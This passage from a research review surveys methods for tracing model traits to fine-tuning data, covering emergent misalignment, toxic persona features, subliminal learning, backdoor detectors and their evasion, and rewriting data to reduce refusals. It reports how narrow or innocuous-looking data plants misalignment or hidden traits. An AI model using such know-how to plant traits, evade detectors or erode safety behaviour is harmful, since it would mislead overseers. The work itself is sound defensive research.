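|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A health question | (3, 4) | (2, 1) | 5 | 2 | 3 |
| A request for a villain's speech | (6, 3) | (2, 6) | 6 | 6 | 0 |

The villain's speech lies further along the evil direction, but the model would already have written something equally villainous, so training on the speech would teach it little about evil. The health answer is worse than what the model would have written. Plain activation therefore ranks the speech first, while projection difference ranks the health answer first.

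The score could predict the effect of training because fine-tuning can act much like adding one fixed vector to the activations on every input. *Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026) points out that if this vector lies along an existing trait direction, fine-tuning is equivalent to steering.

### Emergent misalignment

The main test case for these methods is emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on a narrow set of harmful examples makes a model misbehave on unrelated questions. Betley and colleagues discovered it by training models on 6,000 coding answers that contained security flaws. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) reports that 20% of answers were misaligned on eight selected questions and 6% on a broader set of 48. Most of the effect disappeared when the requests presented the same flawed code as material for a security course.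 A filter that looks only for insecure code would therefore treat the two datasets alike, even though they teach very different things.

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI researchers reproduced the effect in other domains by fine-tuning GPT-4o on incorrect answers about health, law, car maintenance and several other subjects. One model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank when asked for quick ways to make money. Subtly wrong answers caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong ones. Reinforcement learning that rewarded wrong answers also caused misalignment, even though a reward is a single number and carries far less information than a written answer. Wang and colleagues suggest that training may draw on a representation the model already has.

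To find that representation, they trained a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features on GPT-4o's activations for pretraining text. They selected the 1,000 features whose average activity on 44 test prompts increased most after fine-tuning, then added each one to the original model's activations to see which caused misalignment. One feature, which they call the "toxic persona", controlled misalignment most strongly. It was active in every misaligned model they examined. Adding it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and subtracting it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models. Nine other features had increased more, so the size of the increase alone would not have identified this one.

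Wang and colleagues could use the toxic persona feature to tell misaligned models from aligned ones, sometimes before the models' sampled answers showed a problem. The feature is useful as an early warning, but it can only be measured this way after some fine-tuning, so it doesn't predict a dataset's effect in advance. It also doesn't identify which examples are responsible for the misalignment.

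### Trait directions form early in pretraining

A forecast made before fine-tuning can work only if the relevant direction already exists. Moskvoretskii and colleagues looked for four trait directions at 17 pretraining checkpoints of OLMo-3, an open 7-billion-parameter model. Because a model in pretraining can't yet follow instructions, they had it continue stories about a character called Alex, described as either cruel or kind.

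The first usable directions appeared within 0.22% of pretraining. The effect of the evil direction levelled off by about 12 billion tokens, whereas humour barely had a usable direction by the end. The method needs coherent text, so the directions may exist before it can detect them. The earliest directions had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with the final ones, but they could still steer the finished assistant. Results for a second model, Apertus-8B, were similar, except that most evil directions from pretraining had almost no effect on the finished assistant.

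These findings make it plausible that fine-tuning often strengthens traits the model already represents after pretraining. They don't identify which pretraining texts created the trait directions. Researchers could investigate this with an influence function that uses the activation of a trait direction as its query, but they would have to choose the checkpoint carefully because the direction keeps changing during training.

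### From influence functions to projection difference

Kowal and colleagues' method for ranking fine-tuning examples, Concept Influence, uses this kind of query. The query is $f(\theta) = v^\top a(x;\theta)$, the activation of the trait direction $v$ at one layer, where $x$ is a test prompt with a response that shows the trait. In the usual formula, $I(z) = -\nabla f^\top H^{-1}\nabla\ell(z)$, a positive score therefore means that giving example $z$ more weight would raise the activation. *Concept-TRAK* (Park, Lai and colleagues, 2025) applies the same idea to image generators. For a pencil drawing of Pikachu, ordinary attribution mostly finds other pencil drawings, while attribution to the concept "Pikachu" finds pictures of Pikachu.

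Three simplifications turn Concept Influence into projection difference. Let $J_x$ contain the derivatives of the activations on $x$ with respect to the parameters up to the chosen layer, and let $g_z$ be the gradient of the loss on $z$ with respect to the activations at that layer. The chain rule gives $\nabla f = J_x^\top v$ and $\nabla\ell(z) = J_z^\top g_z$. Replacing the Hessian with the identity matrix then gives

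$$I(z) \approx -v^\top J_x J_z^\top g_z = -v^\top M g_z, \qquad M = J_x J_z^\top.$$

This discards the curvature of the loss, so the score now depends on how the network divides its scale between layers, as in the two-parameter network $abx$.

The next step also replaces $M$ with the identity matrix, which leaves $-v^\top g_z$. $M$ describes how much a parameter change made for $z$ carries over to $x$. If the layer only multiplies its input $h$ by a weight matrix, $M$ is the identity matrix times $h_x^\top h_z$, so how much carries over depends on how similar the two inputs are. Suppose the test input is (1, 0), two training examples have inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1), and $-v^\top g_z$ is 2 for both. The formula with $M$ gives scores of 2 and 0, while the simplified formula gives 2 for both because it no longer depends on the test prompt.

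Getting from the two identities to projection difference takes a third step, which replaces $-g_z$ with the difference in activations between the training response and the model's own response. Kowal and colleagues present this as an approximate relation, but the two quantities measure different things. The expression $-v^\top g_z$ is the rate at which the loss on the training response falls when a small multiple of $v$ is added to the activations. The activation difference is how much the model's internal states differ when it processes the two responses. Both may well be large for an openly evil response, but they could disagree for a list of numbers.

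Leaving out the model's own response as well gives plain activation, the fastest method.

### Filtering the data and retraining

Kowal and colleagues filtered four datasets in which half the examples were harmless and the rest contained extreme opinions, bad medical advice, insecure code, or school mathematics with mistakes. They then retrained Qwen2.5-7B on the filtered data and had a language model score how evil the retrained model's answers were.

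Removing the top-ranked examples lowered the score, and training only on them usually raised it. Training on the top 10–20% could produce a more evil model than training on the whole dataset. For insecure code, Kowal and colleagues report a score of roughly 1% after training on all the data and around 10% after training on the selected subset. Harmless examples evidently dilute the effect, so a low score after training on a mixed dataset doesn't show that every part of it is safe.

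The paper's abstract calls the performance of Concept Influence and its approximations "comparable" to that of ordinary influence functions, but in a blog post the researchers write that Concept Influence "consistently outperformed" influence functions. The blog post's description fits the experiments on evil in Qwen, where Concept Influence did best on all four datasets. "Comparable" is a better summary of the whole paper, because projection difference was the best method on two datasets for sycophancy, and Concept Influence did slightly worse than influence functions on real chat data when the selected subset was very small.

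The speed advantage belongs only to the simplified methods, as their times for 1,000 examples show:

| Method | Seconds | Requires a fine-tuned model? |
|---|---|---|
| Plain activation | 57 | No |
| Projection difference | 142 | No |
| Influence functions | 1,161 | Yes |
| Concept Influence | 1,170 | Yes |

The times for the last two methods leave out approximating the inverse Hessian. These methods also used a fine-tuned model's most evil answers as test examples, so they can explain a trait after training, but only the first two methods can predict it beforehand.

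The low-compute methods are least reliable where a warning would be most useful. They did well when the training data resembled the test questions, as with extreme opinions and medical advice. On the mathematics mistakes, plain activation sometimes failed completely to identify the harmful examples, and projection difference was less reliable than the influence-based methods. A wrong sum isn't overtly evil, so there is little reason to expect its activations to lie along the evil direction. Replacing $M$ with the identity matrix may add to the problem, since $M$ matters most when training and test inputs differ.

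The test on real data used OASST1, a collection of conversations written by volunteers, of which about 2–3% are toxic. Training Qwen2-7B on all the English conversations raised its score on a multi-turn conversation benchmark from 38 to 67 and its evil score from about 0.5 to 2.3 out of 100. Training on only the 5% that plain activation ranked as safest gave the same benchmark score and an evil score of 0.8. The reduction in data is impressive, but the safety gain is small in absolute terms. Part of that gain may come from training on less data, because the evil score rose with the amount of data.

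### The same data can have different effects

Projection difference depends only on the data, the original model and the chosen direction. No such score can be right in every case if the result of fine-tuning also depends on how developers train the model. Drake and Eberstadt (2026), in *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, found an example of this when they trained Qwen2.5-32B on the same insecure code in two ways. Full fine-tuning, which changes every parameter, led to misaligned answers 0.3% of the time. LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which freezes the original parameters and trains small matrices added to them, led to misaligned answers 3.4% of the time. The learning rates also differed, so the number of trainable parameters may not be the only cause.

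The harmfulness of the text also predicted misalignment poorly. Among four datasets, advice on extreme sports was rated the most openly harmful, but full fine-tuning on it produced only 6.4% misaligned answers, compared with 21.7% for bad medical advice. Drake and Eberstadt cite OpenAI's finding that about 25% incorrect answers were enough to cause misalignment when the training data was health advice, but about 75% were needed when it was code. An average score over the dataset would therefore need a different threshold for each subject.

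A direction prepared in advance can produce a behaviour without being the one a particular fine-tuned model uses to produce it. Drake and Eberstadt built an evil direction by the *Persona Vectors* recipe and found that adding it caused misalignment in three versions of the model. But removing it from a model trained on bad medical advice did not reduce that model's misalignment. Removing a direction taken from the model's own misaligned answers cut misalignment from about 21% to 10%.

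A more successful test measured how useful the persona direction is for reducing the loss on a dataset. It correctly ranked four datasets by how much misalignment they cause, though a random ordering of four datasets would be correct one time in 24.

Nadaf instead calculated, for each of 75 groups of test prompts, how much the first training step on insecure code would shift the model's preference from an aligned answer towards a misaligned one. These predictions had a correlation of 0.77 to 0.80 with the actual shifts over 375 training steps. However, the method mainly predicts which prompts are easy to shift. At the first step, ordinary chat data pushed the model towards misaligned answers more strongly than insecure code did. And when Nadaf sampled answers, models trained on insecure code were no more misaligned than models trained on the same code with an educational framing.

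*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) reports that activations on the test prompts, measured before fine-tuning, could predict differences in alignment scores between prompts after fine-tuning. It may therefore be easier to predict which questions a harmful dataset will affect than whether a dataset is harmful.

### Controlling the direction during training

If fine-tuning shifts a model along an unwanted trait direction, one could try to block the shift. *Persona Vectors* does this by adding that direction to the activations during training and removing it afterwards. Suppose fitting the data requires activations 3 units further along the evil direction. Ordinary training changes the parameters to supply those 3 units. If the experimenter supplies them instead, the parameters don't have to change, and the model returns to normal once the experimenter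 stops adding the direction.

By the same reasoning, subtracting the direction during training should backfire. If the experimenter subtracts 2 units, the parameters must supply 5, and all 5 remain when the subtraction ends. When Drake and Eberstadt trained models on bad medical advice, subtracting the persona direction raised misalignment from 24% to 50% in a 7-billion-parameter model and from 19% to 28% in a 32-billion-parameter one, averaged over three training runs each. Subtracting random directions of the same length did not raise it.

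Concept ablation fine-tuning removes the direction instead of shifting the activations along it. On every forward pass during training, it replaces the activations $a$ with

$$a - (v^\top a)\,v,$$

where $v$ has length 1. The activations then have no component along $v$ at that point in the network, so training can't reduce the loss by changing it there. Developers run the finished model without this step. According to Drake and Eberstadt, Casademunt and colleagues, who introduced the method in 2025, reduced misalignment from insecure code about tenfold in a 32-billion-parameter coding model and about sixfold in another model.

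Nadaf's version removed a subspace of several directions. Nadaf extracted it from Qwen2.5-14B before any fine-tuning, by giving the model identical responses attributed to either a reckless or a careful speaker. Removing the subspace throughout training on harmful advice cut misaligned answers from 27.7% to 0%, while removing a random subspace of the same size left them at 27.5%. The answers also became more coherent. But the model no longer learned the narrow behaviour in the training data, and its score for that behaviour fell from 0.90 to 0.

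Losing the habit of giving bad advice isn't a problem in itself, but it means the experiment can't show whether the method would block a broad side effect while preserving a narrow skill that the developer wants. In a separate experiment, Nadaf prevented training from changing the parameters along a few related directions. This reduced the model's tendency towards misalignment but also greatly weakened its ability to portray a reckless character on request, which a novelist might want it to do.

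Repairing a model after fine-tuning may sometimes be simpler. Wang and colleagues at OpenAI fully suppressed the misalignment caused by training on insecure code by fine-tuning the model on 200 harmless examples.

### Subliminal learning

All these methods are easiest to apply when harmful data look harmful, at least to the model. In subliminal learning, which Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025, the data show no visible sign of the trait they pass on. For example, a "teacher" model that loves owls writes lists of numbers. The researchers discard any output that refers to owls and fine-tune a "student" on the rest. If the student started as the same model as the teacher, it also comes to prefer owls. *From Data to Behavior* (2026), which proposes predicting such effects from a dataset before training, reports that neither people nor leading language models can reliably spot these signals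 in the data.

Hadley and Gultepe (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, tested whether activations reveal the teacher's trait. They made teachers from Gemma 2B and Llama 3.1 8B, either with a system prompt (standing instructions) about loving an animal or by adding that animal's direction to the activations. They then ran the original model on number lists from the steered teachers and on lists it had written itself for the same kinds of prompts, and compared the average activations. This comparison is essentially a projection difference averaged over a dataset. The difference in activations had no detectable relation to the animal's direction in either model.

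For data from steered Gemma teachers, the average gradient of the loss with respect to the activations did correlate clearly with the correct animal direction. Steering with this gradient moderately shifted Gemma's preferences towards the animal. The correlation was weaker in Llama, where steering with the gradient had no clear effect. For data from prompted teachers, neither the activations nor the gradients contained any relevant signal.

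The third simplification fails in this case. The steered teacher is the original model with $v$ added, so adding $v$ to the original model should make the teacher's numbers more likely, and $-v^\top g_z$ measures this effect. Activations instead reflect how the original model represents the numbers, which is as ordinary numbers. An auditor who stopped at $-v^\top g_z$, one step short of projection difference, could detect some of the data that projection difference misses.

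Researchers disagree about prompted teachers. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) argue in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* that a system prompt also acts mainly by adding a direction, which the student then learns. When they removed this direction from the prompted teacher's activations while the teacher wrote its numbers, the student acquired almost none of the preference. They also found a small but consistent gradient signal along the direction. Hadley and Gultepe could not pass on the trait by training a single added vector on prompted teachers' data, although ordinary fine-tuning on the same data worked very well in Llama.

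The results may conflict partly because the studies used different directions. Blank and colleagues measured the shift that the system prompt causes, mostly in Qwen2.5-7B. Hadley and Gultepe took their directions from requests such as "Tell me about cats", so those directions may miss much of what the system prompt does. This difference can't explain why their trained vectors failed, since training could have found any direction at the chosen layer. The choice of models and layer may also matter.

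Blank and colleagues can also predict which preferences will transfer. Across 16 animals in Qwen, the steering effect of an animal's direction had a rank correlation of 0.75 with the student's later preference for that animal. Preferences for the four animals whose directions had no steering effect did not transfer. But this prediction starts from the teacher's system prompt, which someone checking an unfamiliar dataset wouldn't have. Training matters here too, since the trait transferred only with LoRA and an optimizer that adapts the step size for each parameter, such as Adam, and not with full fine-tuning or plain gradient descent.

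Even the gradient test requires a list of candidate traits. Hadley and Gultepe acknowledge that they probably could not have identified the hidden animals without knowing the correct directions in advance. One experiment by Kowal and colleagues needed no such list, but it could be run only after training. They trained a backdoor into a model with 33 million parameters and used crosscoders to find the features that this training had introduced. They then ranked examples by their influence on these features, which identified the responsible data with an average precision of about 0.95 without a prior description of the backdoor. But those examples contained the trigger phrase in plain text, so they were much easier to separate from harmless data than a teacher's number lists would be.

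## Are joint explanations of data and mechanism more reliable?

Kowal and colleagues traced a backdoor to its training examples by combining influence scores with interpretable features. But the trigger phrase was visible in the text, so a word search might have worked too. To judge whether joining the two kinds of explanation makes either more reliable, we need some tests that a reliable explanation should pass:

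1. **Retraining.** Changing the training data as the explanation suggests changes the retrained model as predicted.
2. **Internal intervention.** Ablating, patching or steering the named component changes the behaviour as predicted.
3. **Stability.** Another random seed or a comparable method gives much the same explanation.
4. **Simple baselines.** The explanation predicts better than random choice, a text search or activation similarity.

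Stability isn't enough by itself. A method that always named the longest document would be perfectly stable and almost always wrong.

### When does agreement count as evidence?

The main argument for joining the fields is that results from one can be used to check results from the other. If a circuit copies repeated text, repetitive documents should rank high among the training data that shaped it. If recipes rank high instead, either the ranking or the account of the circuit is probably wrong.

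The main argument against joint explanations being more reliable is that each contains two claims, and either can be wrong. If a data method and a mechanism method are each right 80% of the time and their errors are independent, both are right only 64% of the time.

Agreement can make up for this, but only when both methods bear on the same question. Suppose each method names one of ten possible sources and is right 80% of the time, and a method that errs picks one of the nine wrong sources at random. Both name the right source 64% of the time. They name the same wrong source in $0.2 \times 0.2 / 9$ of cases, or about 0.4%. So when they agree, the chance that they are right is

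$$\frac{0.64}{0.64 + 0.0044} \approx 99\%.$$

If the methods always make the same errors, they always agree, and their agreement leaves the chance at 80%. Between these extremes, suppose that a common cause, such as a badly estimated gradient, accounts for some share of each method's errors and leads both to the same wrong source:

| Share of errors with a common cause | How often the methods agree | Chance of being right when they agree |
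|---|---|---|
| 0% | 64% | 99% |
| 10% | 68% | 97% |
| 50% | 81% | 88% |
| 100% | 100% | 80% |

When two methods share more errors, they agree more often, but their agreement is weaker evidence that they are right. A high rate of agreement is therefore not reassuring unless we know that the methods work differently.

Many joint methods are too similar to be good checks on one another. Kowal and colleagues correlated the scores of four methods on four fine-tuning datasets. Three of the methods, Concept Influence and two gradient-free methods, used the same trait direction. These three nearly always agreed more with each other than the gradient-free methods did with the fourth method, ordinary influence functions. On three of the datasets, Concept Influence and ordinary influence functions, which both use gradients, had correlations of 0.37 to 0.45. If the trait direction is wrong, all three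 methods that use it will tend to make the same mistakes.

In other cases, the two explanations aren't independent. Chen and colleagues rank texts using a formula for what an attention head does as the query. The ranking therefore can't show that the formula is wrong, and any error in the formula carries over into the ranking.

Still, the evidence that repetition builds induction heads comes from nearly independent experiments. Chen and colleagues ranked natural texts by influence, Aoyama and colleagues trained models on artificial text with chosen amounts of repetition, and Şahin and colleagues excluded repeated pairs from the loss. These experiments used different models and methods, so they are unlikely to share the same error.

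### How well do influence scores find the right data?

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, conclude that influence functions perform poorly in most settings. They fine-tuned Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B on mixed datasets and checked whether the top-ranked training example was of the same kind as the test case. They tried two methods that approximate the Hessian (DataInf and LiSSA), the plain gradient product, and activation similarity, which ranks examples by how closely their activations match those on the test case. These are some of the results for Llama:

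| What the top example should match | Best gradient-based method | Activation similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful request, with half the data harmful | 95.0% | 97.5% |
| Harmful request, with 8% of the data harmful | 7.3% | 97.7% |
| One of five emotions | 33.2% | 88.5% |
| One of ten kinds of arithmetic problem | 99.0% | 100% |
| One of five backdoor triggers | 42.6% | 100% |

Because 8% of the data was harmful, a random pick would be right about 8% of the time. LiSSA and the plain gradient product were right only 0.3% and 0.1% of the time, so their errors weren't just noise. Perhaps a few harmless examples with large gradients ranked first for almost every query.

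Li and colleagues give three reasons for the poor results. The inverse Hessian is hard to approximate at this scale, fine-tuning may stop before the model reaches a minimum, and a change in the parameters may not change the model's behaviour. The query gradient is supposed to deal with the last problem by picking out the parameter changes that affect behaviour. But the query is usually the loss on one text, and that loss can change slightly without affecting what the model writes.

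The scoring also favours activation similarity, because it treats examples of the same kind as the test case as the most influential, and activation similarity is designed to find similar examples. But a very similar example can have had little influence on the model if the model had already learned its content. The results are therefore strong evidence about how well the methods find related examples, but weaker evidence about how well they find the examples that caused the model's behaviour.

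Retraining has also given discouraging results. In *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect* (2026), Rosser and Lee used several attribution methods to choose what to remove from the fine-tuning data of OLMo models. Filtering had little effect on most of the behaviours they targeted, such as bold formatting or telling users that their feelings are valid.

One reader of Rosser and Lee tried a quick replication with the AI model Claude and found that removing bold formatting from the right data helped. The reader measured a starting rate of 69% for bold text, versus 29% in the post, perhaps because the questions differed.

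Removing the most influential examples may change very little if thousands of others teach the same habit, so a failed filtering experiment doesn't prove that the ranking is wrong. Larger groups of documents may therefore be easier to test. *Capability Provenance in Language Models* (Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) found that scores for single documents were too noisy to show which parts of the pretraining data support which abilities, so it added up the scores within 576 combinations of topic and format. Literature was one of the high-scoring topics for a test of social reasoning. Making the model unlearn high-scoring topics harmed the matching ability more than random baselines did. This result held in two other models, although the useful topics differed between training corpora.

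### Rewriting the influential examples

Luo and colleagues tested whether a ranking can be useful even when removing the top examples does little. Their query was a set of 300 unanswerable questions. Rewriting the responses in influential examples changed how often models declined to answer, which deleting or upweighting those examples had not reliably done. The table shows how often each model declined unanswerable questions after Luo and colleagues replaced the responses in 2.5% of the data with refusals to answer:

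| Model | No change | Random examples | Most helpful examples | Most harmful examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo2-1B | 35% | 39% | 43% | 49% |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 48% | 48% | 56% | 63% |
| Gemma3-4B | 42% | 47% | 63% | 49% |
| OLMo2-7B | 47% | 50% | 60% | 63% |

"Helpful" and "harmful" here refer to the predicted effect of the original responses. Using influence scores to choose where to rewrite worked better than choosing at random, though the models also declined somewhat more questions that they should have answered.

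On the smallest model, Luo and colleagues compared nine ways of choosing examples to rewrite. Choosing by influence scores had the largest lasting effects, ahead of TRAK and an activation direction for unanswerable questions. The responses in the examples furthest along that direction were often refusals already, which left little to rewrite. When the aim was to make the model answer more often, choosing by the direction had a stronger effect early in training, but influence had the larger effect by the end. The comparison did not include a plain search for prompts with similar wording, which might also have found good examples to rewrite.

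The advantage over random choice was less consistent for safety refusals. Luo and colleagues rewrote responses so that OLMo2-7B would comply with harmful requests. On one test, its safety score fell from 0.79 to 0.33 with the most helpful examples and to 0.35 with random ones. On another, it fell from 0.84 to 0.42 with the most helpful examples and to 0.63 with random ones.

These experiments show that influence scores can find examples where a different response would have a large effect, but not that the original responses created the behaviour. An influence function predicts the effect of giving an example more or less weight, and that prediction failed.

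### Different circuits for the same behaviour

Explanations of mechanisms have a similar problem, because several sets of components can seem to explain the same behaviour. In *Mechanistic Unveiling of Transformer Circuits*, Zhang, Hu and Wang (2025) looked for the circuit that a fine-tuned GPT-2 uses to complete sentences like "Amy and Laura bought a snack, and Laura gave it to" with the right name, in this case "Amy".

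The study used three methods that estimate from gradients how much each connection between components matters. EAP (edge attribution patching) uses the gradient at one point. EAP-IG averages gradients at points between a clean and a corrupted input, and EAP-IG-KL does the same with a different loss. When each method kept 100 connections, the EAP circuit contained 12 components (attention heads and MLP layers), the EAP-IG circuit 27, and the EAP-IG-KL circuit 23. Of the 35 components that appeared in at least one circuit, only 6 appeared in all three.

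Some of this disagreement arises because EAP is less accurate. With about 800 of the model's 32,491 connections, the other two methods' circuits scored above 0.8 on a measure of how much of the model's performance they preserve, whereas EAP's never reached 0.6. But the 100-connection circuits from EAP-IG and EAP-IG-KL shared only 16 of 34 components, even though the two methods differ only in their loss. If several components can do the same work, a small change in method may be enough to select different ones.

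Roles can also move between components. In the largest Pythia model that Chen and colleagues retrained, other heads partly made up for a weakened induction head. The same texts tend to matter for different induction heads, so the link between repetitive text and copying may be more stable than the link between repetitive text and any particular head.

Zhang and colleagues combine their circuits with influence functions by computing the influence of an input on itself:

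$$I(x,x) = -\nabla L(x)^\top H^{-1}\,\nabla L(x).$$

They calculate this for each token in a prompt, using only the circuit's parameters in one layer at a time. The size of the result measures how strongly training on the token would change the loss on that same token. From the changes across layers, they infer that the model first identifies the names, then interprets "gave", and finally determines who receives the gift.

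The scores don't support such a detailed account. One prompt, about Christina and Amy at a restaurant, ends with "Amy gave a ring to". Both occurrences of "Amy" score 0.906 in the first layer of the EAP circuit, yet only the second identifies Amy as the giver. The prompt's opening word, "Then", scores higher than "gave". These scores may depend much more on the word itself than on its role, and no intervention tests the proposed chain of reasoning. The method also scores words in a prompt, not training examples, so it can't explain where the circuit came from.

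### Tracing changes in a simplified model of refusal

For many behaviours, nobody knows the circuit. *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution* (Habibi, Lee and Seif El-Nasr, 2026) avoids this problem by fitting a simple regression to the model's behaviour and tracing how training examples change the regression. The paper studies when Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct refuses a request.

For a set of prompts, let $X$ contain the activations of 75 sparse autoencoder features and let $Y$ contain the log-probability that the model answers "I can't". The regression coefficients are

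$$W = U^{-1}X^\top Y, \qquad U = X^\top X + \lambda I,$$

where $\lambda$ keeps the coefficients small. A positive coefficient means that the feature predicts refusal. Habibi and colleagues then take one training step on a single example and measure how much $X$ and $Y$ change. To first order, the coefficients change by

$$\Delta W \approx U^{-1}\big[\Delta X^\top (Y - XW) - X^\top \Delta X\,W\big] + U^{-1}X^\top \Delta Y.$$

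So a training example can change how strongly prompts activate the features ($\Delta X$) or how likely the model is to refuse those prompts ($\Delta Y$).

Suppose there is one prompt and one feature, with an activation of 2 and a log-probability of −6, and $\lambda$ is zero. The coefficient is $-6/2 = -3$. If training raises the log-probability to −4, the coefficient becomes −2. If training instead raises the activation to 3 and leaves the log-probability at −6, the coefficient also becomes −2. In both cases it moves towards refusal, but in the case where only the activation changed, the model is no more likely to refuse than before. A change in a coefficient therefore doesn't imply a change in behaviour. (The first-order formula puts the coefficient at −1.5 when the activation changes, but the error is smaller for small training steps.)

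Habibi and colleagues applied this to 100 refusals of harmful requests and 100 helpful answers to harmless ones. For a feature that responds to requests to characterize religious and ethnic groups, both kinds of example changed the activations about equally, but the refusals raised the probability of refusal more than the helpful answers did. Single examples also had unexpected effects. A refusal to write a story about murdering a warthog moved a feature for violent scenes towards refusal but moved a feature for copyright requests towards compliance.

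These findings are about the regression, and the regression predicts the model's refusals only moderately well:

| Prompts | Regression | Always guessing the more common outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful and harmless | 69.6% | 68.0% |
| Harmful only | 67.3% | 62.6% |
| Harmful only, balanced | 63.9% | 50.0% |

The regression's coefficients can also be misleading. In five of six versions, the feature with the largest positive coefficient was associated with less refusal. Habibi and colleagues think the regression uses this feature to offset the others.

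They also retrained the model without examples whose main effect was on unrelated features. A language model judged the answers to 200 prompts:

| Training data | Correctly refused or answered |
|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 85.0% |
| All 200 examples | 79.5% |
| Flagged examples removed automatically | 80.0% |
| Flagged examples removed after human review | 84.0% |

The gain of 4.5 percentage points from human review amounts to nine answers, and the gain from the automatic filter amounts to one. The original model did better than any fine-tuned version on this measure. On a probability-based score over 5,000 prompts, however, the human-reviewed version came first, with 86.7% compared with 81.2% for the original.

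Habibi and colleagues used one random seed and didn't remove random examples for comparison. The filtered datasets also had a different balance of refusals and helpful answers. Most of the gain came from fewer refusals of harmless requests, and removing some refusals from the data might have achieved this without the regression. The reviewers might also have spotted the same bad examples just by reading them.

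### Comparing new inputs with trusted examples

Keenan and colleagues use an attribution method to study mechanisms. Their backdoor detector compares an input's loss with the losses on trusted examples. Because it doesn't depend on activation patterns, it may still work when activation-based detectors fail.

Their language-model experiments show why that matters. The table gives the chance that a detector rates a random backdoored input as more suspicious than a random normal one, so guessing would give 0.5:

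| Detector | Trigger that depends on context | Model trained to hide its backdoor |
|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.554 | 0.660 |
| Mahalanobis++ | 0.581 | 0.853 |
| TED | 0.761 | 0.910 |
| Autoencoder | 0.454 | 0.365 |
| Comparison with trusted examples | 0.982 | 1.000 |

The first four detectors all inspect activations. Three of them performed close to chance on the context-dependent trigger, so their agreement would have been weak evidence. Agreement between one of them and the trusted-example method should be stronger evidence. Keenan and colleagues suggest combining the two kinds of detector but haven't yet measured how independent the errors are.

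The results for image models are good but less striking. On the defence score they use, a method that does nothing gets 0.5. When 0.1% of the training images were poisoned, their best method for checking inputs one at a time scored 0.63, against 0.59 for the strongest alternative. They also chose the detection threshold that gave the best score, which a user facing an unknown attack couldn't do.

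### Accuracy, cost and readability

The table compares these methods with the joint methods from earlier sections. "Not tested" means the study doesn't report such a test for its main scores.

| Study | Compared with | Retraining | Internal intervention | Stability | Simple baselines |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | Random texts and texts with matching phrases | Passed in small models | Passed for induction heads | Similar rankings across seeds | Better than both |
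| Eichin and colleagues | TracIn, TRAK and a pruning method | Weak for training examples | Passed for parameters and layers | Pruning repeated five times | Mixed |
| Kowal and colleagues | Influence functions and activation-based scores | Passed | Earlier work steered with the directions | Similar in two models | Mixed |
| Habibi and colleagues | Unfiltered data and the more common outcome | Inconclusive | Used only to choose a layer | Similar rankings on large prompt sets | Small gain on one set of prompts |
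| Luo and colleagues | Eight other ways of choosing examples | Failed for weights, passed for rewriting | Not tested | Similar in four models | Mostly better |
| Keenan and colleagues | Backdoor defences and activation-based detectors | Doesn't rank training data | Not tested | Similar across sampler settings | Better |
| Zhang and colleagues | Three circuit finders | Doesn't rank training data | Tested for circuits, not token scores | Circuits differ | Not tested |

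Chen and colleagues have the most complete evidence, but they didn't compare their ranking with one from ordinary influence functions on the whole model. Their experiments therefore show that the joint explanation works, but not that it works better than data attribution alone.

Kowal and colleagues did make that comparison. For the "evil" trait in Qwen, replacing the usual query with a trait direction made the ranking more accurate with almost the same compute. The gain doesn't hold everywhere, since plain activation gave the best results on real chat data.

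Other benefits are mainly savings in computation. Chen and colleagues restrict the calculation to one head, which makes larger models practical to study but leaves out any influence that passes through other components. Tracing a head took 384 GPU-hours in a model with 7 billion parameters, about 33 times as long as in a model 500 times smaller.

Joint explanations can also be easier to read, which is a separate benefit. Kowal and colleagues grouped influential training examples by sparse autoencoder feature to explain why a fine-tuned Qwen model gave violent advice about revenge. Ordinary influence functions pointed to features for legal terms, tax relief and food, while Concept Influence pointed to features for conspiracy theories, crime and historical oppression. The Concept Influence features are much easier to connect to the model's answer, and filtering by them also changed the "evil"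 trait more. However, the features came from an autoencoder trained on a different model, Gemma, so they describe what the training texts are about but can't show which parts of Qwen those texts changed.
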